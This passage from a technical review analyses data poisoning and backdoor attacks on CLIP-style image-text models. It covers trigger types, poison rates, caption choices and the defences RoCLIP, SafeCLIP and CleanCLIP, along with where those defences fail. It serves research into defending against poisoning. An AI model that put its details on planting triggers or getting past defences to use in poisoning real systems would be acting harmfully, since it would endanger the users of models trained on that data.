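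Attacks that tie the trigger to an image provide another test. *BadEncoder* (2021) changes the image encoder directly so that it encodes triggered images much like a reference picture of the target class, which should affect a classifier trained on images. On traffic signs, the attack succeeded 99.3% of the time with a trained classifier, against 5.4% for an encoder without the backdoor, and it also worked in zero-shot classification. But when *BadCLIP++* reproduced the attack, it succeeded 89% of the time in zero-shot classification and only 1.4% with the ImageNet probe. Either the reproduction differed in some important way, or the position of the triggered images is only part of the explanation.

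When Xiang and colleagues reproduced Carlini and Terzis's backdoor, it succeeded on 100% of triggered CIFAR-10 images both in zero-shot classification and with a classifier trained on frozen image embeddings. Across three training runs, its success rate with the trained classifier averaged 99.98%. The backdoor had almost no effect on image-text retrieval, though, even with the same poisoned model.

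Their setting was easier for the attacker because it had only ten classes, including the target "airplane", and the poisoned model classified about 98% of the clean images correctly. In a model that fits ten classes this well, images close to the word "airplane" are probably also close to real airplanes. Switching from zero-shot classification to a linear probe may therefore help a user avoid a backdoor in a general-purpose model, but this isn't guaranteed.

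### Whether the captions have to copy the prompts

An attacker who copies CLIP's 80 prompts as captions, instead of taking captions from the training data, has to know how the user will build the classifier. If the attack required copying the prompts, it would be much less general.

A rough calculation suggests that it shouldn't matter much once there are many captions. Every class uses the same 80 templates, so treat each class vector as the sum of a part $m$, which comes from the wording of the templates, and a part $b_c$, which comes from the class name. The comparison between two classes is then

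$$u\cdot(m+b_{\text{ball}})-u\cdot(m+b_{\text{dog}})=u\cdot(b_{\text{ball}}-b_{\text{dog}})$$

Making an image more similar to sentences beginning "a photo of a" doesn't favor any class, because it raises the image's similarity to all thousand classes. Template captions would still have an advantage because they contain little besides the class name, whereas found captions mention other things, such as houses and point guards. Averaging over a few hundred found captions removes most of the effect of these details. The details matter more with only three captions, so copying the prompts should help most in that case.

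The text encoder doesn't add up parts this neatly, so answering the question requires experiments. The closest comparison comes from three published backdoor results that use a patch trigger and a ResNet-50.

| | Carlini and Terzis | Huang and colleagues | Huang and colleagues, clean-label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captions | found in the data | prompt templates | the images' own |
| Poison rate | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.07% |
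| Poisoned pairs | 300 | about 230 | about 1,600 |
| Success rate | 50% | 100% | 95% |

Differences in training may explain part of the gap between template and natural captions. Template captions had double the success rate, and natural captions needed seven times the poison rate to come close. But Huang and colleagues also used a learning rate five times as high, ten times the weight decay (a penalty that keeps the network's weights small) and the AdamW optimiser instead of SGD with momentum. Their 100% success rate also comes from a single model.

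The clean-label result is even weaker evidence about captions. In that attack, the patch appears only on images whose captions already mention bananas, and most of those images presumably show bananas. The model can match such a pair by recognising the fruit, so learning the patch helps much less. That alone could explain the higher poison rate, which is also not an exact minimum.

Huang and colleagues report one sign that the captions change what the model learns. One detection method looks for the smallest part of an image that is enough to produce its embedding. It ranked poisoned images above clean ones 97% of the time in the template attack, but did no better than chance in the clean-label attack. They suggest that template captions give the model one strong keyword, much like a class label, while natural captions teach it something more varied. The two attacks also used different images,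 so their explanation remains a guess.

Found captions can be enough for targeted poisoning. Huang and colleagues used them in all four of their successful attacks, though with far more than three captions each time. Carlini and Terzis don't specify which kind of caption produced their 40% success rate with three pairs. They write that they stopped relying on the prompts when they turned to backdoors, which suggests that at least some of their targeted attacks had used them. Copied prompts may therefore partly explain that result, which used the fewest pairs in this literature.

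Later work doesn't settle where *CleanCLIP*'s poisoned captions came from. Yang and colleagues took their captions from the training data and list *CleanCLIP* among the papers that did the same. Niu and colleagues, who followed *CleanCLIP*'s attacks, describe the poisoned captions as filled-in templates. It is therefore unclear which side *CleanCLIP*'s 95% success with only 75 pairs supports.

No published experiment appears to replace found captions with templates while keeping everything else the same. The closest is a test in *BadCLIP++* that changed only the wording of the captions. Mixing the target's description with other content cut the success rate of an existing attack from 98.8% to 63.2%. So caption wording alone can make a large difference, at least when a trained model is trained further. But the test compared two kinds of composed caption, so it doesn't show how much an attacker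 gains by copying the prompts.

### What other prompts do

The user's wording may also matter. Niu and colleagues' detection method uses two alternatives to the standard templates: sentences written by GPT-4 about each class's shape, colour, structure and behaviour, and a standard prompt followed by an irrelevant sentence, such as one about sunshine on a city street.

For each image, they measured how much its similarity to the classes changed between the detailed descriptions and the prompts with irrelevant sentences. A clean photo of a goldfish should fit a description of fins and scales better than a remark about a street. The similarity changed much less for triggered images, so a small difference was a sign of a backdoor. With "ant" as the target, a randomly chosen image with the patch showed a smaller difference than a randomly chosen clean one 99% of the time. Niu and colleagues reason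 that a meaningless pixel pattern can't match a rich description. The poisoned model has learned to connect the patch with the class name, but the patch lacks the features a longer description would mention, such as legs and antennae. If so, prompts that describe the classes in detail might weaken the attack, but the detection scores don't show how often it would still succeed.

In prompt learning, users replace the template's words with vectors that they tune on a few labelled images. *BadCLIP* (Bai, Gao and colleagues, 2023; a separate line of work from *BadCLIP++*) showed that these learned prompts can carry a backdoor while CLIP's weights stay fixed. With one labelled image per class, the attack succeeded 98% of the time on a collection of car photos. When Xiang and colleagues analysed a reproduction of the attack, the trigger and the learned prompt together succeeded on every image,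 but either one alone succeeded about 10% of the time, which is chance level for ten classes.

That attacker controls the prompts and is therefore stronger than one who can only add pairs to the training data. Learning prompts from clean images might be safer than using standard templates, because labelled photos would help set the class vectors, as they do in a linear probe. But the text encoder would still produce those vectors, so the protection would probably be weaker than a probe's.

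## What happens when the training objective is changed

The loss pulls each image towards its paired caption. If this is how the model learns a false association, then a training method that interrupts the pull should stop the attack, even with the poisoned pairs still in the data. Researchers have built several such methods as defences. Most change more than one thing at once, but some of the papers also report results with individual parts switched off.

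### Matching images to borrowed captions

RoCLIP, the method in *Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, keeps a pool of caption embeddings from recent batches, about 2% as many as there are pairs in the dataset. In every third epoch, it ignores the caption that came with an image and uses the closest caption in the pool instead. With $u_j$ for the image embedding and $\mathcal{P}$ for the pool, the loss replaces the image's own caption embedding $v_j$ with

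$$v_{\text{near}(j)} = \underset{v\,\in\,\mathcal{P}}{\arg\max}\; u_j\cdot v$$

In one epoch out of three, RoCLIP swaps each image's caption for another. A clean dog photo usually gets another dog caption, so the model still learns roughly the right thing. The attacker's dog photo should also get a dog caption, or a random one, as long as the model doesn't yet place it near basketball captions. In the other two epochs, each image keeps its own caption. RoCLIP also crops, flips, blurs and recolours the images throughout training, and swaps, deletes or replaces words in the captions.

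The RoCLIP tests used 1 million pairs from CC3M, 24 epochs of training, and 16 target photos that each had 50 false captions. The model from ordinary training misclassified 15 of the 16 photos as the attacker wanted (93.75%), and the RoCLIP model misclassified two (12.5%). RoCLIP also cut the success rate of a backdoor with 150 triggered pairs from 78% to 0%. When RoCLIP used the pool every second epoch, no targeted attacks succeeded at poison rates up to 0.5%, and 12.5% succeeded at a rate of 1%.

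RoCLIP probably doesn't work by reducing how often the model meets a false pair. The pool was in use for only eight of the 24 epochs, so training still matched each target photo directly with a false caption 800 times. *ToxicTextCLIP*'s attack succeeded on most of its targets after 350 such matches. The RoCLIP researchers also tested removing most of the poisoned pairs. Using their knowledge of which pairs were poisoned, they set a similarity threshold that removed 85% of them, along with 23% of the clean pairs. That left seven or eight false captions per photo, and the attack still succeeded 58% of the time.

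The epochs that use RoCLIP's caption pool probably undo some of the damage. Whenever RoCLIP pairs the poisoned photo with a dog caption from the pool, training moves the photo's embedding closer to dog captions, which ordinary training doesn't do for this photo.

A smaller experiment tested the pool and the alterations separately, using 100,000 pairs with 15 poisoned and 90 triggered ones. The last column gives linear-probe accuracy on CIFAR-10.

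| Training | Targeted attacks | Backdoor | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75% | 42.3% | 62.1% |
| Altered images and captions only | 12.5% | 0.33% | 72.9% |
| Caption pool only | 0% | 0.67% | 60.1% |
| Both | 0% | 0% | 67.1% |

The pool stopped nearly every attack, which fits the idea that the attacks work through direct matching. But altering the images and captions did almost as well, even though it left the contrastive loss unchanged and still matched every image to its own caption. This may have worked against the backdoor because the researchers always put the patch in the top left corner, and random crops and flips remove or move it. Carlini and Terzis had found that 75 poisoned pairs did almost nothing when the patch appeared at random positions. Against targeted poisoning, the alterations perhaps make it harder for the model to learn one exact photo as an exception.

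A more recent method also reassigns captions. *Pre-training CLIP against Data Poisoning with Optimal Transport-based Matching and Alignment* (2025) matches images to captions by comparing sets of detailed image and text features, instead of one image vector and one text vector. It reports lower attack success than ordinary training and better accuracy than earlier defences, but the method needs extra computation.

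### Keeping suspicious pairs out of the matching loss

SafeCLIP, by the same three researchers as RoCLIP (Yang and colleagues), instead tries to recognise the false pairs before the model has learned them, and then trains on their images and captions separately.

Training starts with five epochs of unimodal contrastive learning. The image encoder learns to group similar images and the text encoder similar captions, without matching images to captions, so a dog photo moves towards other dog photos and basketball captions move towards one another. The model then trains once on all the pairs with the ordinary contrastive loss, at a hundredth of the normal learning rate. This is enough to match large groups, such as dog photos and dog captions, but too little to teach the model an exception, such as a dog photo paired with a basketball caption.

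After that pass, true pairs tend to have a higher similarity than false ones. SafeCLIP fits two overlapping bell curves to the similarities and treats a pair as safe if it has a more than 90% probability of belonging to the curve with the higher mean. Of 1 million pairs, about 11% qualified at first. SafeCLIP then applies the matching loss only to the safe pairs and continues to train on the images and captions of the risky pairs with the unimodal losses. After each epoch, it ranks the pairs again and enlarges the safe set by 1% of the data.

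At a poison rate of 0.05%, targeted poisoning of CC3M succeeded for 15 of 16 target photos with ordinary training and for none with SafeCLIP. SafeCLIP also cut the success rate of the patch backdoor from 100% to 0% and that of a faint overlay from 100% to 0.3%. On Visual Genome, it again stopped every targeted attack, while RoCLIP let through 37.5%. But at a poison rate of 0.1%, one of the 16 targeted attacks succeeded on the 1-million-pair dataset, and at 0.5% the warm-up could no longer separate most of the false pairs from the true ones.

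Yang and colleagues also varied the warm-up and measured how many of the poisoned pairs ended up in the safe set.

| Matching passes | Unimodal epochs | Poisoned pairs that got into the safe set |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 12.28% |
| One | 1 | 1% |
| One | 5 | 0.09% |
| One | 10 | 0.03% |
| Two | 5 | 6.8% |

Of the 500 poisoned pairs in a million, 0.09% is less than one pair and 6.8% is 34. One more pass, still at a hundredth of the normal rate, made many more false pairs look true. Without a matching pass, the filter had no basis for telling true pairs from false ones. If the safe set had its usual size of about 11% of the data, a random choice would have let through nearly as many poisoned pairs as the filter did.

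These figures describe only the filter, and Yang and colleagues don't report how often the attack succeeded after two passes. With a single pass at ten times the usual warm-up rate, still no attacks succeeded, so the method seems to tolerate somewhat more early matching than one would expect from the table.

The unimodal losses also matter after the warm-up. When Yang and colleagues dropped them for the risky pairs, 12.5% of the targeted attacks succeeded on each of three datasets. The unimodal training apparently keeps moving poisoned images closer to other images of their true class, so fewer poisoned pairs enter the safe set later.

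SafeCLIP gives better evidence about the channel than RoCLIP does, because the model still trains on the poisoned photos and the basketball captions. Their presence in the data doesn't produce the false association as long as the loss never matches the photos with the captions. But SafeCLIP also alters the images and captions of the safe pairs, and the RoCLIP experiment showed how large an effect that can have on its own.

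A test by Huang and colleagues supports this concern. They found that SafeCLIP's filter ranked a random poisoned pair as more suspicious than a random clean one 83% of the time for the patch, but only 57% of the time for a faint overlay. Guessing would give 50%. A filter that weak could hardly have cut the overlay attack's success rate to 0.3% on its own. However, their overlay and training setup differed from those of Yang and colleagues, so the filter may have worked better in the original experiment.

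### The price in accuracy

The two papers report different effects of RoCLIP on accuracy. The table gives the change compared with ordinary training, in percentage points averaged over ten image collections.

| Method and test | Zero-shot | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| RoCLIP, in its original test on 1 million pairs | −1.1 | +5.9 |
| RoCLIP, in the SafeCLIP comparison on CC3M | −9.7 | −8.3 |
| SafeCLIP, in the same comparison | +0.9 | +0.5 |

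In the later comparison, Yang and colleagues measured zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet of 19.4% for the ordinary model, 18.2% for SafeCLIP and 5.8% for RoCLIP. Some of RoCLIP's lower accuracy may come from shorter training. They used RoCLIP's pool every second epoch and trained RoCLIP for 24 epochs, because longer training makes it easier to poison. They trained the other two models for 48 epochs.

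Altering images and captions during training improved accuracy a lot in the 100,000-pair experiment, but the ordinary model apparently trained without these alterations. If so, SafeCLIP's near-zero average change in accuracy combines a gain from the alterations with a drop from keeping most pairs out of the matching loss early in training. SafeCLIP also lengthens training by about 30%.

### The same losses on clean and poisoned data

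*CleanCLIP* tries to repair the model after it has been trained on poisoned data. It fine-tunes the model on 100,000 clean pairs, using the ordinary contrastive loss plus a unimodal contrastive loss for images and another for captions. Each unimodal loss pulls together two versions of the same item, such as a photo and a recoloured copy, and pushes different items apart.

The researchers also tested each loss separately and used the combined losses during the original training on poisoned data. The table gives attack success rates on ImageNet for four backdoors, each with 1,500 poisoned pairs.

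| Training | Patch | Faint overlay | Slight warping | Patch, true captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned data, matching loss only | 99.94% | 99.45% | 99.17% | 83.58% |
| Poisoned data, matching and unimodal | 90.72% | 99.16% | 88.42% | 0.01% |
| Repair on clean data, matching only | 99.8% | 99.0% | 98.0% | 70.12% |
| Repair on clean data, unimodal only | 0.9% | 0.5% | 0.02% | 0.9% |
| Repair on clean data, both (CleanCLIP) | 10.46% | 9.8% | 0.1% | 11.08% |

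Repairing with the matching loss alone barely affected the three backdoors with false captions because, as in the original training, no clean pair contradicts the association. The unimodal losses alone removed every backdoor, but they let the image and caption embeddings drift apart. For the model with the patch, zero-shot accuracy fell from 19.1% to 13.1% with the unimodal losses alone, but only to 18.1% when the matching loss was included.

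The unimodal image loss trains the encoder to give a photo and its altered copy similar embeddings, so the encoder has to respond to features that survive the alterations. This also weakens the trigger's effect. In the poisoned model, the embeddings of a photo with and without the faint overlay had an average similarity of 0.19, compared with 0.80 in a model trained on clean data. CleanCLIP raised the poisoned model's figure to 0.72. The clean data doesn't pair the trigger with "banana", so training on that data doesn't restore the link once it has weakened.

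When the model trains on poisoned data, it sees the false pairs in every epoch, and the matching loss renews the link between the trigger and the banana caption each time. The unimodal losses don't prevent this, because an encoder can give a photo and its altered copy similar embeddings and still link the trigger to the caption. Combining them with the matching loss stopped only one attack, in which every patched image had a true banana caption. The encoder can probably match those images to their captions by the fruit alone.

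Yang and colleagues go further and say that training on poisoned data with the CleanCLIP losses can make an attack more successful. They reason that the unimodal losses gather the triggered images into one cluster and the false captions into another, which makes it easier for the matching loss to connect the two. They cite their earlier RoCLIP paper as evidence, but its experiment doesn't show such an increase. On 100,000 pairs, adding the unimodal losses cut the success rate of targeted poisoning from 75% to 25% and left that of the backdoor at 49%. *CleanCLIP*'s own table shows no increase either. The unimodal losses mostly fail to protect a model that trains on poisoned data, but there is little sign that they make attacks more successful.

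The unimodal losses may, however, make the backdoor harder to remove later. Verma, Bhatt and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Backdoor Mitigation in Vision-Language Models Depends on the Pre-training Objective*, trained models on poisoned sets of 3 million and 6 million pairs, some with only the matching loss and others with the unimodal losses as well. They then tried to repair each model with CleanCLIP, and counted the repair as a success only if the model kept most of its zero-shot accuracy. CleanCLIP worked on the models trained with the matching loss alone but failed on those trained with both kinds of loss, even after an extensive search for better settings. The results differed in the same way when a few poisoned pairs remained in the supposedly clean data used for the repair.

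One explanation is that CleanCLIP works only if its losses are new to the model. A model already trained with the unimodal losses fits them with the backdoor intact, so more training on the same losses would change it little. But in this experiment the models with the extra losses were also more accurate, and Verma and colleagues describe only a correlation between the stronger training objectives and backdoors that resist removal. Their result also doesn't show whether either objective makes a backdoor easier to plant.

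The image alterations used in training may matter as much as the loss. *Perturb and Recover* (2024) tested triggers with a regular structure, such as stripes or text blended into the picture, and CleanCLIP failed to remove them. When the researchers added stripes to CleanCLIP's alterations, it removed the stripes but still failed on the text. The paper's 2026 version reports that such triggers also get past RoCLIP. The researchers suspect that both methods work best when the alterations happen to resemble the trigger. If so, some of their success comes from the choice of alterations and reveals little about the matching loss.

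### Replacing the batch softmax

The defences so far change which images are paired with which captions. SigLIP keeps the original pairs but scores each image-caption combination separately, without a softmax, so the captions in a batch no longer compete. If this competition makes CLIP easy to poison, SigLIP should be harder to poison.

The derivative gives some reason to doubt that. For an image and caption with similarity s, let the model's probability of a match be

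$$q(s) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\big(-(s-\theta)/\tau\big)}$$

where $\tau$ is the temperature and $\theta$ the similarity at which the model is undecided. SigLIP learns the equivalent of both. Apart from a constant factor, the loss pulls an image towards its own caption with strength $(1-q)/\tau$, and pushes it away from every other caption with strength $q/\tau$. As with CLIP, the pull is strongest when the model considers the pair a mismatch.

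Suppose the temperature is 0.01 and the threshold 0.20 in the earlier example of the dog photo among 1,024 pairs. The photo has a similarity of 0.10 to its false basketball caption, so the pull toward that caption is almost 100, the maximum. A dog caption with a similarity of 0.30 pushes the photo away almost as strongly, and the other captions together contribute only about 2. A softmax at the same temperature gives nearly the same numbers.

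The two losses differ when the batch contains several dog captions. The softmax divides a total push of at most 100 among them, while in SigLIP each one can push with a strength of up to 100. SigLIP's pull towards basketball doesn't depend on the rest of the batch. Removing the softmax therefore ends the competition between captions but keeps the pull that teaches the model a false match.

The available experiment is consistent with this. In *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment*, Chen, Gui and colleagues (2025) mainly study attacks on models trained on images alone, but they also trained three image-text models on triggered images paired with sentences about a target class.

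| Model | Accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16, further trained | 60.2% | 100% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16, further trained | 65.1% | 99.0% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32, trained from scratch | 16.2% | 93.1% |

The attack worked almost as well on SigLIP as on CLIP, so SigLIP's training did not make it immune. But the comparison can't show whether one is easier to poison than the other, because both results are close to the maximum. Even if SigLIP needed three times as many poisoned pairs as CLIP, an attack that used far more than either needed would still succeed on both.

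The amount of poison also seems to have been large. Chen, Gui and colleagues report 250 poisoned images in a sample of 50,000 pairs and give the rate as 0.05%. Those counts make it 0.5%, which is 50 times the rate in Carlini and Terzis's backdoor experiment. The stated percentage would be right for a sample of 500,000. The sample size does look odd, since 16.2% accuracy on ImageNet is about what Huang and colleagues reached with 2.3 million pairs.

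The SigLIP model had also finished its original training before it was poisoned. Its text encoder already encoded the target word's meaning, and its image encoder could already recognise thousands of things, so the extra training only had to attach the trigger to an existing concept. A model that starts from random weights has to learn the concept and the false association together, over a long run dominated by clean pairs. Ordinary CLIP is also easy to poison through further training. *CleanCLIP* trained OpenAI's pretrained model for five epochs on 500,000 pairs, of which 1,500 were poisoned, and the resulting backdoor worked 94.6% of the time.

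Chen, Gui and colleagues also don't specify whether they used SigLIP's own loss or CLIP's for the further training. If they used CLIP's, the result shows only that SigLIP's weights can be backdoored. The table has no SigLIP model trained from scratch, and no work from 2026 seems to have tested one. The argument that poisoning doesn't require the softmax therefore depends more on the derivative than on this experiment.

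### Cleaning the data and leaving the loss alone

SafeCLIP's success may come from its filter rather than its different objective, because keeping a false pair out of the matching loss has the same effect on that loss as deleting the pair. Huang and colleagues removed the 10% of CC3M that their outlier detector ranked as most isolated, then retrained from scratch with CLIP's ordinary loss. The success rate of most backdoors fell below 1%, with little change in accuracy. For the patch backdoor, removing 1% of the data was enough.

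A model can therefore train with the unchanged contrastive loss and stay almost free of the backdoor if the false pairs are removed from the data. Together with SafeCLIP, this shows that the attack depends on matching false pairs. It doesn't show that contrastive matching is unusually easy to exploit, because any method that learns from labels would also be unaffected by a false label it never trained on.

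Using a captioning model to rewrite every caption before training would also separate the images from the attacker's text. The loss and the images would stay the same, but the attacker would no longer choose the words. The poisoned dog photo would presumably get a caption about a dog, and the attack would fail if the false association comes from the attacker's caption. An attack that puts a patch on real banana photos could still work, since the new captions would still mention bananas. A captioning model that relied on a poisoned image encoder might also repeat the false association in its captions.

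No published poisoning experiment appears to have tried this. The nearest result is in *Perturb and Recover*, whose repair method completely removed a backdoor using only synthetic clean data. That shows synthetic data can help clean a trained model, but the model had already learned from the attacker's captions.

The most direct test of the loss would train one model from scratch with CLIP's loss and another with SigLIP's, keeping the false pairs, images, alterations and length of training the same. Since even a little poisoned data can saturate the success rate, the test would have to start with a few poisoned pairs and add more until each attack begins to work. The defences don't provide this comparison, because RoCLIP changes the captions and alters the images, SafeCLIP also changes which pairs the model matches, and CleanCLIP adds clean data after the attack has succeeded.

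## Comparison with supervised labels

Papers on poisoning CLIP often state that attacks on ordinary supervised models, which learn from images with class labels, require far more poisoned data. Yang and colleagues put the difference at four orders of magnitude, and Huang and colleagues write that successful attacks on supervised models generally poison 1% to 10% of the training data. If the difference came from the contrastive and supervised loss functions, it would be strong evidence against contrastive training.

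### Where the four orders of magnitude come from

The comparison goes back to Carlini and Terzis, who compared the 0.0001% poisoning rate of their targeted attack with an average of 1% for earlier clean-label attacks, which is 10,000 times higher. They also mention an attack on semi-supervised learning, in which a model learns from a few labelled images and many unlabelled ones. That attack needed 0.1%, or 1,000 times their rate.

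Both comparisons change the training loss as well as whether the attacker can supply false labels, so the ratios combine the two effects and can't be used to measure either one. An attacker on CLIP, which trains with a contrastive loss, can write false captions. The clean-label attacker must use correct labels, and the semi-supervised attacker adds only unlabelled images.

The 1% figure is doubtful. Carlini and Terzis cite two papers for it. One, *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*, by Saha and colleagues, isn't a supervised baseline. The other, *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, by Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), added 50 poisoned images to the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a rate of about 0.1%. The network then classified a chosen bird photo as a dog in about 60% of trials. With that baseline, the gap is three orders of magnitude.

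Huang and colleagues cite no source for their range of 1% to 10%. Published rates often reflect what researchers chose to test. For example, Khan and Abusager (2026) tested rates of 5%, 10% and 20% on small pictures of digits and clothing in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*. Their backdoors succeeded at least 96.67% of the time, even at the lowest rate, so the results don't show how little poison the attack needs.

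### Why a true label makes the attack harder

*Poison Frogs!* presents a clean-label attack of the kind described earlier. The attacker alters a correctly labelled frog photo so that its internal features resemble those of, say, an airplane photo, hoping that a network trained to classify the altered photo as a frog will also classify the airplane as a frog.

But the airplane photo isn't in the training data, so the network can fit every training image and still classify the airplane correctly. That happened when Shafahi and colleagues trained all the layers of a network with one poisoned image. The early layers changed until the altered frog had the features of a frog again, while the airplane's features stayed close to those of other airplanes. To make the attack work, they had to alter dozens of different photos and blend a faint copy of the target image into each.

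Shafahi and colleagues note that an attacker who controls the labels has a "straightforward one-shot attack". The attacker adds the target image itself to the training data with the wrong label, and a network that overfits will repeat the error. They report no test of this. The attack is the supervised counterpart of targeted poisoning in CLIP, because in both cases a model makes the mistake the attacker wants by fitting its training data.

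### Five false labels among 600,000 faces

Researchers had attacked supervised models with a few false labels years before CLIP. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) worked with a face-recognition network and about 600,000 video frames of 1,283 people. In one attack, they made five copies of a photo of one person, added slight random noise to each, and labelled them as someone else. They then trained the network from scratch, and in all ten runs it gave the false name to the original photo and to all 20 new noisy copies.

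They also planted backdoors. In one, they pasted purple sunglasses onto 57 faces and gave them all the same false name. The network then gave that name to about 90% of faces with the sunglasses. In another, they blended a faint Hello Kitty picture into whole photos. Huang and colleagues later used this trigger on CLIP, which allows a fairly direct comparison. The CLIP results in the table are for ResNet-50 encoders.

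| Attack | Model | False labels or captions | Poisoned examples | Poison rate | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One image | CLIP | Yes | 3 | 0.0001% | 40% |
| One image | Face classifier | Yes | 5 | 0.0008% | 100% |
| One image | CIFAR-10 classifier | No | 50 | 0.1% | about 60% |
| Small patch | CLIP | Yes | 300 | 0.01% | 50% |
| Sunglasses | Face classifier | Yes | 57 | 0.0095% | about 90% |
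| Hello Kitty overlay | CLIP | Yes | about 2,300 | 0.1% | 75.9% |
| Hello Kitty overlay | Face classifier | Yes | 115 | 0.019% | 83.0% |

When both attackers may use false labels, the gap for a single image shrinks from a factor of 10,000 to about 8, and the attack on the face classifier succeeded more often than the one on CLIP. CLIP was no easier to backdoor than the face classifier. The sunglasses trigger in the face classifier needed about the same poison rate as the patch in CLIP, and the Hello Kitty overlay needed about a fifth of the rate it needed in CLIP.

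The remaining factor of 8 may come mostly from dataset size. The attacks used three and five examples, and Chen, Liu and colleagues report no attempt with fewer than five. Carlini and Terzis found that the number of poisoned pairs mattered more than their share of the data. If that holds here, comparing rates makes the model with the larger dataset look easier to poison than it is. Fifty poisoned images are 0.1% of CIFAR-10 but would be 0.0017% of CC3M.

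The face experiments also differ from the CLIP ones in ways that probably helped the attacker. The faces were cropped and aligned, so the sunglasses always covered the same region, which was much larger than CLIP's patch. Training lasted up to 450 epochs instead of 30. Each epoch used 90 images per person, so how often a poisoned image appeared depended on how many images there were of the person it was falsely labeled as. For a person with the average number, about 468, the five poisoned images would have appeared about 430 times in total, compared with 90 times for the three CLIP pairs. The 57 sunglasses images would have appeared about 4,400 times, roughly half as often as the 300 patched pairs. Judged by the number of appearances, neither kind of model was consistently easier to poison.

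As in CLIP, the attack's success depended heavily on the trigger. When large black-framed glasses were blended faintly into 57 training images, the attack succeeded only 7.25% of the time. With 577 images, still less than 0.1% of the data, it succeeded over 90% of the time with every pair of glasses in that test.

Chen, Liu and colleagues also attacked a network that others had trained on clean faces, training only its last layer on the poisoned data. Five noisy copies of a photo were again enough every time. Some backdoors needed up to ten times as many images as before, but an overlay of random noise succeeded 99.86% of the time with 11 images. That is 0.002% of the data, a fifth of the rate in Carlini and Terzis's backdoor experiment. An attacker who can choose the labels therefore doesn't need to poison 1% of a supervised model's training data.

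### The same gradient with a fixed target

The losses of CLIP and of an ordinary classifier have gradients of the same form, the prediction minus the target, but they move the image towards different kinds of vector. The label "basketball" always refers to the same weight vector, so 35 mislabelled copies of a dog photo all pull in one direction. Thirty-five captions that mention basketball pull in 35 directions that only partly overlap, so less of each step is useful than with a fixed label. If two such captions have an average similarity of ρ, each one moves the photo along the shared direction only $\sqrt{\rho}$ times as far as a pull straight along it would. That is 63% as far for a ρ of 0.4 and 32% for a ρ of 0.1, the two values in the earlier illustration.

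With a fixed label, the network also has no harmless way to fit the false example. The classifier uses the same weight vectors in training and afterwards, so the attack succeeds whether the network moves the photo's features or the boundary between the classes. Shafahi and colleagues observed both effects, even with true labels. When they trained only the last layer, one poisoned image turned the boundary by 23 degrees on average. When they trained all layers with 50 poisoned images, the boundary turned by only a fraction of a degree and the target's features moved instead. CLIP, by contrast, can fit a false pair by moving the caption's embedding, and Carlini and Terzis say contrastive models are harder to poison than supervised ones in this respect.

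A classifier's outputs also always include the true class. Once the network recognises dogs, every training step on a mislabelled dog photo pushes it away from "dog" more strongly than from any other class. A CLIP batch may contain no caption about a dog, so a dog photo with the wrong caption is not always pushed away from a correct description.

None of these differences lets an attacker poison CLIP with fewer examples than a supervised classifier would require. Free text mainly gives the attacker a wider choice, since a caption can name any concept, while a false label has to come from the classifier's list.

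Carlini and Terzis suggest one reason CLIP might be easier to poison. Their attack relies on overfitting, and contrastive models have a larger gap between training and test performance than supervised ones. But the face classifier correctly classified 99.94% of its training images. A network that fits nearly all its training data will usually fit a few mislabelled images too, whichever loss it uses.

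Supervised datasets get most of their protection from the people who label or check the images. This protection doesn't depend on the loss, because the checking happens before training. Chen, Liu and colleagues had to imagine an insider on the data-collection team to explain how false labels would get in, whereas CLIP's attacker only has to post an image with some text. A CLIP model trained on hand-checked captions would have the same protection, which a classifier trained on unchecked hashtags would lack.

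### Contrastive and supervised training under the same rules

A comparison is fair only if both attackers follow the same rules about labels. In *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks*, Li, Pang and colleagues (2023) compared supervised training with contrastive training on images alone. The contrastive attacker had no labels or captions to falsify, so they did not let the supervised attacker falsify labels either.

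For both objectives, the attacker put the trigger only on images of the target class and could use 1% of the training data. All the models were ResNet-18s, and Li and colleagues set the training times so that supervised and contrastive models reached similar accuracy on clean images. The table gives attack success rates for a spectral trigger, which strengthens a certain frequency across the whole image and survives cropping and recolouring. MoCo is a contrastive method that takes its negatives from a queue of earlier images.

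| Dataset | Supervised | SimCLR | BYOL | MoCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 31.5% | 98.3% | 61.5% | 89.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 83.7% | 98.1% | 82.5% | 88.8% |
| ImageNet100 | 84.2% | 42.4% | 45.1% | 48.1% |

The contrastive models were easier to attack on CIFAR-10 and harder on ImageNet100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes. On CIFAR-100 the results were close.

However, a 1% budget covers more of the target class when a dataset has more classes. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so 1% of the data is a tenth of the target class. CIFAR-100 and ImageNet100 each have 100 classes of equal size, so 1% is the entire target class. If Li and colleagues applied the budget literally, every target-class image used to train the supervised models on those two datasets had the trigger. That could explain why the attack on supervised models was so much more successful there than on CIFAR-10.

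The choice of trigger also affects the ranking. With a small patch, the supervised attack succeeded 66.7% of the time on CIFAR-10 and over 98% on the other two datasets. Li and colleagues also tried using a separate network to generate a new trigger for each image. With these triggers, the supervised attack did so poorly with true labels that the team switched to false ones, and it then succeeded 96% to 99% of the time.

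*Repurposing and Evaluating the (In)Feasibility of Dataset Poisoning enabled Watermarking* (Dai, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested six published attacks on image-only contrastive models, again at a 1% poison rate. On CIFAR-10, the spectral trigger reached 97.9% on SimCLR and about 66% on BYOL, close to the earlier results, but did no better than chance on MoCo v2, an improved version of MoCo. On ImageNet100, it was near chance on all four contrastive methods tested, even lower than Li and colleagues had found.

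But on ImageNet100, the attack by Chen, Gui and colleagues succeeded nearly every time on three of those four methods and about 85% of the time on MoCo v2. It places a triggered image next to a picture of the target class, so random crops of the combined image often pair one with the other. The low ImageNet100 figures in the table therefore probably reflect a weak trigger more than any resistance in contrastive training. The results depend so much on the trigger and dataset that they don't show either objective to be generally easier to poison.

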